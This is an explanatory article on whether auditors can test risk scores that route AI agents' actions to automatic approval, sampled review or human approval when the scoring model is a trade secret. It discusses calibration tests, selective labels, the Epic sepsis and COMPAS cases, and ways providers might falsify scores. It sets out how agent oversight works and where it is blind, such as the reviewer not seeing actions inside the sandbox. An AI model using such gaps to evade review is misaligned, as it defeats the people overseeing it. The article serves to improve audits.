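# Can auditors meaningfully review AI oversight decisions when the risk metric is a trade secret?

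## What is graded oversight, and what changes when its risk score is secret?

Graded oversight means supervising an AI system more strictly where the estimated risk is higher. A scoring model gives each action a risk score, a number or label that estimates how likely or how severe a harm is. The score determines whether the action runs unattended, gets checked afterwards or waits for a person to review it. Companies mostly use graded oversight for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments on somebody's behalf. The provider, the company that owns the scoring model, may keep the model's workings secret. An auditor checking whether the right actions reached a person then has to assess thousands of decisions based on scores that nobody outside the provider can recompute.

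### Why people see only some of the actions

Asking a person to approve every action works badly as a safeguard. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

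Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The 13.6% figure may well be too low for an engineer on a live system. The drop over a session is harder to explain by the setting, which was equally artificial throughout. People also seem to read more carefully when there is something worth reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

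The usual remedy is to require human decisions only at defined points. Designers choose those points by how risky an action is, how easy it is to reverse and how sensitive the data are, and they loosen the approval rules for an agent with a good record. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how few actions can reach a person, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited permissions) and ran without review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer route by itself, and the other three reached the user.

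Three interruptions in 10,000 actions is a small burden, but it leaves nearly all oversight dependent on the sandbox boundary and the automated reviewer being right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can also allow a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorization, so an auditor who knew only the risk level could misread the decision.

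Some schemes grade whole agents or systems. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, rate the autonomy of a financial institution's agents from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions, much as US banks have long sorted their statistical models into risk tiers. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose monitoring with occasional intervention for low-risk systems and active human participation for riskier ones. For agents, though, there is a good argument for deciding action by action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular action. They place the decision at each tool call, when the agent tries to act on something outside itself, and want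 a person to be able to trace and contest the decision afterwards.

### One decision from start to finish

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a scoring scheme and a worked example in which a web-browsing agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing a user's personal data.

The inputs are facts about the situation. The website is on an untrusted domain, nobody has verified the user, it is evening, and the data are of medium sensitivity. The scoring model is a language model that rates the action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context where the dimension applies. A weighted average then turns the ratings into one score out of 100:

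$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Here $s_{c,d}$ is the rating on dimension $d$ in context $c$, $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of that context within the dimension (these weights add up to 1), and $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension.

The sign-up form scores 58. A threshold is a score at which a case moves from one level of oversight to the next, and a tier is the range of scores between thresholds. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest thresholds at 30 and 60, which give three tiers: approve automatically, apply a safeguard, and escalate to a human. The form falls in the middle tier, so the agent pauses and submits it only after the user has confirmed which email address to use and completed an identity check. The software then logs the score, the highest-rated dimensions, the user's decision and the safeguard. The log should also record the outcome, in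 this case whether the user turned out to want the account, but the sample entry has no field for it. Without that field, nobody can later test whether 58 was a sensible score.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. The three highest ratings in the example are 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, which average 0.69. If only those three dimensions had counted, and had counted equally, the form would have gone to a human. Even when the formula is published, the score still depends on a language model's ratings, and a different model might give different ones.

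### A running example

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month. A secret scoring model predicts the probability that each action will do harm, such as by deleting files somebody needs or sending private data to a stranger. The thresholds are 1% and 10%.

| Tier | Actions a month | Average predicted harm | Expected harmful actions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | Runs automatically |
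| Medium | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | Runs; people check a sample afterwards |
| High | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Waits for a person's approval |

If the predictions are right, 470 of the month's actions are harmful or would be if they ran. The high tier holds 1% of the actions and 43% of the harmful ones, so reviewers spend their time well there. But 90 harmful actions are in the low tier, which nobody reviews, and the company learns about them only if someone complains or happens to find the damage. In the high tier, an action that a reviewer refuses never runs, so nobody observes what it would have done. Both kinds of missing outcome make the score harder to test.

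### Calibration, ranking and honesty

A risk score can fail in three ways, and an auditor who rules out one learns little about the other two.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so about 2% of the actions scored at 2% should turn out harmful. Suppose the low-tier actions in the example actually cause harm 0.5% of the time. Then 450 harmful actions a month run unattended, and the company that agreed to automatic approval based on the 0.1% figure gets five times the harm it accepted. The low tier is still the safest of the three, but the score understates its risk.

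Ranking ability is how well a model scores riskier actions above safer ones. In the example, 470 of 100,000 actions are harmful, so a model that gave every action a score of 0.47% would be perfectly calibrated. But it would be useless for choosing which actions a person should see. The company would have to pick the 1,000 actions for human approval at random, and could expect to catch about 5 harmful ones instead of the previous 200, on the generous assumption that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

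Real systems often supply a ranking and no probability. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a score that predicts whether a change to Meta's code will cause a production incident. Meta sets its thresholds as percentiles. By default, changes written by people must rank among the safest 5% to qualify for automated review, while AI-written changes from some trusted sources need only rank among the safest 50%. If every change became twice as likely to cause an incident, the ranking would stay the same, so the same number of changes would go through without human review and cause twice as many incidents. Adams and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing the threshold, not checking whether predicted risks match actual incident rates. They report that changes reviewed by the automated system cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the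 rate of other changes. A lower rate is expected because the system selects low-risk changes, and without the absolute rates an outsider can't tell how much harm a given percentile lets through.

AURA's score of 58 is a weighted average of ratings and is not a probability either. Asking whether it is calibrated makes no sense until someone measures how often actions scoring around 58 cause harm.

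Honesty concerns the provider's conduct. A score is honest if the declared model produced it at the time of the decision, and the provider applied the declared thresholds and reported the number unaltered. Suppose the approval queue is overflowing and the provider's staff change 200 of the 20% scores to 0.1%. Those actions now run without approval, and about 40 of them can be expected to do harm, yet the scoring model's calibration and ranking ability are unchanged. A provider can also honestly report the scores of a bad model.

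### What makes something a trade secret

The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than "anything the company would rather not show". Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information qualifies only if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that the wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the international treaty on the subject. American law has the same structure. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined* gives juries three conditions, and the U.S. Code (2021) expressly lists formulas, methods, programs and codes among the things that can qualify.

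A scoring model can clearly meet this test, though perhaps not all of its parts do. Weighted averages are a standard method, but a provider's particular weights can qualify because the European definition covers the precise configuration of components as well as the components themselves. A monthly count of harmful actions is less likely to qualify, because the provider would have to argue that secrecy gives the count commercial value, and embarrassment alone is a poor argument for that. The condition about reasonable steps leaves some room for audits, since a provider can show its formula to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and still meet that condition, so the formula remains a trade secret.

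### Which parts are secret

"The score is secret" can therefore mean different things. The score has at least six separable parts, and companies have published details of some and withheld others.

| Part | In the running example | What developers have published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the model receives about an action, such as the command and its destination | Satta Chiris and Mishra list the inputs for their sign-up case |
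| Formula | The rule that turns inputs into a probability | Satta Chiris and Mishra give theirs in full |
| Weights | The numbers inside the rule | Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest shares of 50%, 40% and 10% for three groups of dimensions |
| Thresholds | 1% and 10% | Adams and colleagues give several of Meta's percentiles |
| Validation data | Past cases on which the provider tested the score | Trębacz and colleagues report results on synthetic cases: the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions |
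| Outcomes | Which actions later turned out harmful | Adams and colleagues give incident rates relative to other changes |

A provider can keep one part of its oversight system secret and still disclose others. OpenAI publishes the written policy for its Codex reviewer in a public code repository, so anyone can read what the reviewer is supposed to block, but it keeps the weights of the language model that applies the policy private. Meta has published its thresholds but not its scoring formula. Thresholds deserve more attention than they tend to get, because a provider gives up little by revealing them and they can make the score irrelevant. One organization inside Meta set its threshold for bot-written changes so loosely that it effectively bypassed the score and relied on a language model's review of the code. An auditor who had studied every detail of the scoring model but didn't know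 that threshold would have badly misjudged how the organization supervised its bots.

An auditor also needs to know which harm a score measures. Microsoft rates accounts in its identity service as low, medium or high risk, and tells customers that the level reflects its confidence that an unauthorized party knows the account's credentials. The service also covers AI agents. According to Microsoft, a risk level of this kind is the only condition that access policies for agents can use. A default policy blocks agents rated high risk. An agent about to delete the wrong database could correctly be rated low risk if it hasn't been compromised.

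### Who the auditor is

Auditors differ in what they may see and whom they may tell. The provider's internal auditors can in principle inspect every part in the table without endangering the secret, but they are employees who answer to the management whose score they are checking. If the company running the agent bought the score from a separate provider, the company's internal auditors are outsiders to that provider and may see only a label and a log.

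Hired auditors come from an outside firm or research group. Their contract sets which parts they may inspect and whether they may publish, and the company under audit usually pays them. Regulators, unlike hired auditors, can have the legal power to demand documents, and they can often receive secrets without passing them on. Their review depends on what their statute lets them demand and how much of it their staff can understand.

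The public includes researchers, journalists, customers and the people an agent's actions affect. They can use what the provider publishes and, where a service is open to them, submit inputs and observe the results. The legal definition of a trade secret restricts this group most, because a provider can show a formula to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret status, but a formula disclosed to everyone no longer meets the definition's first condition.

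## Can an auditor test calibration without seeing the formula?

Yes, provided the auditor can see the scores and find out what happened afterwards. Calibration is a relation between those two things. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) gives the condition in symbols for a model $f$ that assigns each case $x$ a probability, with $y = 1$ if the predicted event happens and $y = 0$ if it doesn't:

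$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f(x) = \ell\,] = \ell \quad \text{for every } \ell$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases that receive the score $\ell$. The equation uses only the model's output, so the same check works on a neural network, a weighted average or a person's guesses. The auditor needs a list of actions with their scores and, for each action checked, a finding on whether it did harm. The provider has the list, but the findings are usually much harder to get.

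### The reliability table

The simplest check groups actions by score and compares predicted with observed harm. Take the running example and suppose, unrealistically, that the auditor knows what all 100,000 actions did, or would have done if they had run. The reliability table might look like this:

| Tier | Actions | Predicted rate | Predicted harmful | Actually harmful | Actual rate | Gap (percentage points) |
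|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 450 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 270 | 3% | 1 |
| High | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 150 | 15% | 5 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the table into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of actions in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - p_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of actions in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of actions, $o_b$ is the observed rate and $p_b$ is the predicted rate. For the table above, this gives $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 5 = 0.5$ percentage points.

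With an ECE of half a point, the month had 870 harmful actions where the score predicted 470, and most of the excess ran with nobody watching. A score with perfect low and medium tiers, and a high tier where 70% of actions were harmful instead of 20%, would have exactly the same ECE. That would be a much smaller problem, because a person reviews every high-tier action. An auditor who receives only the ECE can't tell these two scores apart, so a provider that publishes an ECE should publish the table with it.

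The result also depends on how the auditor groups the scores. Ten equally wide groups (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) would put 99,000 of the 100,000 actions into the first one. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that groups with equal numbers of cases give more accurate estimates. In the example, though, ten groups of equal size would put the medium and high tiers together in the last one. One tier had 90 more harmful actions than predicted and the other had 50 fewer, so the errors would largely cancel out. It seems best to divide the scores at the thresholds first, because oversight changes there, and then to make groups of equal size within each tier.

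The same simulations showed that the estimate is biased, most of all for perfectly calibrated models, because the formula counts every gap as positive, even those due to chance. If a sample of 3,000 actions should contain 3 harmful ones, the actual count will differ from 3 by about 1.3 on average even when the score is exactly right. The auditor mostly needs to know the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that, for an error built from absolute gaps like this one, an estimate is unbiased if it correctly places the true risk above or below the score in every case.

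### A sampling test from start to finish

In practice nobody has looked at the 90,000 low-tier actions, but the auditor can draw 3,000 of them at random and have people review each one. If the claimed 0.1% is right, the sample should contain about 3 harmful actions. If the true rate is 0.5%, it should contain about 15. The count varies by chance, and for rare and independent events the chance of finding exactly $k$ follows the Poisson distribution, where $\lambda$ is the expected number:

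$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The auditor sets a failing threshold before the review begins. Suppose the score fails if reviewers find 8 or more harmful actions. For each possible true rate of harmful actions, the chance that the score fails is the sum of the probabilities of every count from 8 upwards.

| True rate in the low tier | Expected in 3,000 | Chance that the score fails |
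|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as claimed) | 3 | 1.2% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 26% |
| 0.3% | 9 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 15 | 98% |

An accurate score therefore fails about 1% of the time (the false alarm rate), and a score that understates the risk fivefold fails about 98% of the time (the test's power). But the test misses a twofold understatement three times out of four. Catching one as reliably as a fivefold understatement would take a sample of about 30,000, a third of the tier. At five minutes per action, that is 2,500 hours of review instead of 250. So somebody has to decide beforehand how large an error matters. That is a decision about acceptable harm, which the provider shouldn't make alone. Bank supervisors use a similar counting test, the Basel backtest, on banks' own risk models.

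Passing the test is weaker evidence of calibration than it sounds. If a score passes with 7 harmful actions, the observed rate is 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09% to 0.48%. That result is consistent with the provider's claimed rate, but also with a rate nearly five times as high. The auditor should therefore report the count and the interval, not just that the score passed.

If an auditor samples 3,000 actions and finds none harmful, they can rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample that size would contain no harmful actions with probability $e^{-3}$, or 5%. The tier could still produce almost 90 harmful actions a month if the rate were just under 0.1%. Finding none in a sample of 300 would rule out only rates above 1%, the tier's threshold. If the true rate were 0.5%, an auditor with that sample would find nothing 22% of the time.

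All of this assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they miss half of the harmful actions, the chance of catching the fivefold error drops from 98% to 48%. A reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless action in a thousand harmful doubles the expected count for an accurate score, which then fails about a quarter of the time. Because few actions are marked harmful, a second reviewer can easily recheck them. To measure how often reviewers miss harm, the auditor can add known harmful actions to the sample and count how many the reviewers notice, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If reviewers caught harmful actions only as often as those testers refused them, 13.6% of the time, they would find about 2 out of 15. Reviewers who work afterwards and can look at the damage ought to do better, but the auditor should measure whether they do.

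The Poisson calculation also assumes that harms occur independently, but agents' mistakes often come in bursts. One badly configured agent could delete forty files in an afternoon and determine the result of the whole test. The auditor can count affected sessions or customers instead of individual harms, or widen the interval to allow for clusters.

### Missing outcomes

Outcomes that a company already records, such as complaints and incident reports, would be far cheaper to use, but they can make a bad score look good. Suppose users notice and report one in five of the 450 harmful low-tier actions in the reliability table. The company would then record 90 harmful actions, the same number that the score predicted.

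The high tier has the opposite problem. Suppose the predicted harm rate of 20% is correct, so 200 of the 1,000 actions would do harm. Reviewers refuse 300, including 160 of the harmful ones, and approve the other 700, of which 40 do harm. An auditor who counts outcomes only for the actions that ran will observe a harm rate of 5.7%. The score is calibrated but seems to exaggerate the risk more than threefold, because the reviewers stopped most of the harmful actions.

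Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get an outcome. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem called "verification bias", the error that arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, cites work on this bias from 1983.

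Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate measured on cases with known outcomes may differ from the true rate no matter how large the sample is. If the log contained everything that influenced the reviewers, an auditor could adjust for it. But a reviewer may have refused an action because of a phone call or a hunch, which the log wouldn't record. Lenders face the same problem because the applicants they reject never get a chance to repay. One common response is to extrapolate from the accepted applicants, but *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that such estimates rest on assumptions that the data can't supply.

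Random review supplies the missing information about low-tier actions, because that information exists and only has to be looked up. This is the practical reason for drawing 3,000 actions at random instead of starting from complaints. Random review doesn't work for blocked actions, which never ran and so have no outcomes to check. An auditor could in theory ask the company to let a random selection of them run, but nobody should run an action with a 20% chance of harm to check a statistic.

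Disagreement between reviewers provides some information. If a lenient reviewer approves the kind of action that a strict one refuses, the outcomes of the approved actions show what the refused ones would have done. This fails for actions that every reviewer refuses, which are often the most dangerous. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that when one of the possible decisions hides the outcome, the cases where people find that decision very easy never appear in the outcome data, so anything a model learns about them is extrapolation.

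The auditor then has to rely on judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions with ordinary measures where the outcome is known and with experts' estimates of what would have happened where it isn't. An auditor can treat blocked actions in the same way. People who took no part in the original decision judge which of the 300 blocked actions would have done harm, without seeing the scores. If they settle on 160, the high tier has 200 harmful actions and the score passes. If the judges' totals range from 130 to 190, the tier's harm rate is between 17% and 23%, and the auditor can report that range. An engineer can also sometimes replay a blocked command on a copy of the system to see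 what it destroys, which isn't possible with patients.

### Who draws the sample and who defines harm

The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list of the month's actions. If the provider picks the 3,000 actions, it can choose ones without problems, and even an honest provider may leave out those that are hard to retrieve. The provider should hand over the list, with scores, before it learns which actions the auditor will check. It could still alter the scores first, and the auditor would need different checks to catch that.

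Defining harm is harder because the auditor has to know what the score is for. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a proprietary score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits, using three established definitions of sepsis. The definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases in the same visits, so the choice of definition alone changed the number of bad outcomes by a factor of about 2.5.

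A company supervising AI agents will also have to decide whether, say, a deleted file counts as a bad outcome if the user restored it from a backup within the hour. If the provider can decide this after seeing the results, it can pass almost any test. The definition should therefore be written down before anyone draws the sample, and someone with no stake in the result should have the final say. The provider should still be heard, because a score meant to predict data loss hasn't failed if it doesn't predict rude emails, though it may be the wrong score for the company. If the parties can't agree, the auditor can run the test under both definitions and publish both results.

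The reviewers shouldn't see the scores either, since a label of "low risk" may well discourage a careful look.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score from the medical software company Epic Systems. The first version, released in 2018, became the best-known case of outsiders testing a secret risk score. It spread to hundreds of US hospitals and calculated a new score for each patient every 15 minutes.

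Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model in 2021 using their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, with sepsis occurring in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers already had the data they needed because the hospital was a customer and its records included both the model's scores and the patients' outcomes.

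The Michigan researchers measured ranking ability by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also judged the calibration poor.

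Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to define the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way partly predicts what doctors have already noticed. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis, but considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

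Later work largely supported the Michigan result for the first version, though performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual evaluations have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

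Epic released the second version in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version beat the old one everywhere. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and the four systems recorded between 0.82 and 0.92. But a given score meant different things in different places:

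| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or raise far more alarms. Likewise, in graded oversight, an auditor can infer little about a model's calibration at one customer from a test at another, particularly if the provider tunes the model for each.

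An exclusion rule also affects these figures. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as misses, the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only 42% of all cases. An auditor of AI agents should ask which actions never receive a score and what happens to them.

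The unit of counting matters about as much. Of Michigan's flagged patients, 13% had sepsis at some point in their hospital visit, but only 2% of individual scores above the same threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. A provider could truthfully report whichever figure it preferred.

Wong and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with testing any score already in use. Their definition of sepsis required that a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps create the outcome the alert predicted. A septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes it less likely that alerts had a large effect on recorded cases. Dutta and colleagues avoided the influence of alerts by recording the model's scores without showing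 them to clinicians. A company considering buying a risk score for its agents could do the same for a few months while its existing oversight continues.

The silent test showed that the score was not a probability. A score of 60 didn't correspond to a 60% risk, and even among patients with very high scores, the share with sepsis never exceeded 50%. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, Dutta and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 under the sepsis definition used to train the model. That is an average gap of 5 percentage points between the rescaled scores and the observed sepsis rates, in a population where 2.9% of patients had sepsis. An auditor of such a score can measure the risk in each score range on one sample, then test whether those rates hold in a later one.

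None of these studies needed the formula to establish how well the score worked, but knowing something about how it was built helped explain its failures. For example, Wong and colleagues suggest that the first version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input, which would let it "predict" sepsis that a doctor was already treating.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on the risk that they will reoffend. Northpointe treats how it weighs the factors in the score as a trade secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, describes how reporters tested the tool without Northpointe's cooperation. They used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. They kept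 the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. Following Northpointe's guide for practitioners, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants with whether they reoffended, treating every score above 4 as higher risk. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

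Northpointe and several academics replied that the score passed the appropriate test. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63% of the black and 59% of the white ones reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their facts right and that the two findings are connected. For any group,

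$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk. In the Broward data, $p$ was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose a score had the same PPV of 60% and the same FNR of 35% in both groups. The formula would then give a false positive rate of 45% in the first group and 28% in the second. With unequal values of $p$, no score short of a perfect one can equalise all three quantities.

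"Calibration" in the COMPAS dispute meant that a given score corresponded to the same reoffending rate in both groups. This is a weaker requirement than predicted risk matching observed risk, because a COMPAS score of 7 isn't a probability. But the same arithmetic applies to any score. If one customer's agents do more harm than another's, oversight based on a calibrated score will generally also hold up a larger share of the first customer's harmless actions. A calibration test won't show this, so the auditor has to calculate the error rates separately. Even then, statistics alone can't determine whether the difference is unfair.

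ProPublica also made an error in its outcome data. It kept people scored too late for a full two-year follow-up only if they had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, but the error distorted the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, which is the kind of figure a calibration test relies on. Outsiders could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

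Eric Loomis received a six-year prison term in Wisconsin after COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. He argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation was secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis had seen the score and could argue against it, and that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that accompanied it. But the court forbade judges to treat the score as the deciding factor. It also required reports containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that the method is proprietary, that no study had validated the score on Wisconsin's population, that some studies raised concerns about minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment. *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social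 Justice* (Moore, 2017) notes that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, and argues that trade secret law, unlike patent and copyright law, lacks any mechanism for weighing the public interest against the owner's.

Defendants can catch clerical mistakes by checking their own answers, but no single defendant could have tested calibration, which is a property of many cases together. The trade secret didn't prevent the state from testing it by comparing Wisconsin's scores with its criminal records. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for its corrections officers in 2012, and New York had already published a validation study of its own. The court treated the lack of a local study as a reason to require a warning. The missing study was arguably a bigger problem than the missing formula and would have been easier to fix.

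### Rare disasters, new versions and small groups

A sample of 3,000 is almost useless for detecting very rare harms. Suppose one low-tier action in a million wipes out a company's database. The sample has a 0.3% chance of containing such an action. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would have to check 3 million low-tier actions, the tier's entire output for 33 months, and find no such action. Calibration also counts a lost database and a lost draft as one harmful action each. For catastrophic harms, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the results of submitting dangerous test actions to see whether they land in the high tier. These tests can reveal dangerous actions that the metric rates too low, but not how often real agents take them.

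A test result also applies only to the version that produced the scores. If the provider replaces the model halfway through the month, the auditor has two samples of 1,500. With a failing mark of 6, which keeps false alarms under 1%, the chance of catching a fivefold error in a given version falls from 98% to 76%. A provider that updates its model every week could make testing impossible without intending to. Every record therefore needs a version number, which reveals nothing about the formula. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as agents take on new kinds of work. Dutta and colleagues kept the model version fixed, measured its ranking ability each week from March to August 2024, and found no decline. Few companies that buy risk scores have hundreds of thousands of recorded outcomes for such a check.

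Small groups are the hardest to test, and an overall average can hide large errors in them. In ProPublica's data, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, but only 48% of the women. Broward County had thousands of defendants, enough to detect a difference of that size. Dutta and colleagues had nearly 200,000 hospital visits but still had too few cases in some groups. Among the 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics, exactly one had sepsis under two of their definitions. The AUC for obstetric patients was 0.04 under one of those definitions and 0.80 under the other.

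Suppose payments make up 1% of the low tier in the running example, or 900 actions a month. A random sample of 3,000 actions will contain about 30 payments, far too few to test. The auditor can sample payments more heavily, but even reviewing all 900 would catch a fivefold error only about two-thirds of the time. Pooling several months helps if the model stays the same for that long.

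## How could an auditor tell that a reported score is dishonest?

A calibration test is bad at catching dishonest scores. Suppose the provider's scores are accurate until its staff change 200 of the 1,000 highest from 20% to 0.1%, as in the earlier case of the overflowing approval queue. The low tier now has 90,200 actions, of which 130 are harmful instead of 90. An auditor who reviews 3,000 of them would find 4.3 harmful ones on average instead of 3. With a failing mark of 8, the score would fail only about 7% of the time. The high tier still looks accurate too, because about 160 of its remaining 800 actions are harmful, which is 20%.

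To catch this, the auditor has to find out where the scores came from, and accuracy says little about that.

### Ways to mislead an auditor

A provider has at least five ways to mislead an auditor who sees only the scores it reports.

| What the provider does | In the running example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a different model during the audit | A stricter model scores the auditor's test actions | The scores that ordinary customers get for the same actions |
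| Edits scores afterwards | Staff change 200 scores from 20% to 0.1% | Copies that somebody else stored at the time, or a recalculation from the original inputs |
| Moves a threshold quietly | For one busy week, approval starts at 15% instead of 10% | A log of each action's score and the oversight it received, with dated thresholds |
| Leaves out awkward records | 40 actions that did harm are missing from the month's list | An independent count, for instance from the systems on which the agent acted |
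| Gives a plausible but false explanation | The provider says only the command and its destination matter, but large customers also get lower scores | Scoring the same action twice with only the customer changed |

None of these checks requires the auditor to read the formula. Most need records, and some need someone to run the scoring model.

Companies have behaved differently under observation before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what came up, so the regulators' results then mostly reflected how well Meta had predicted their searches.

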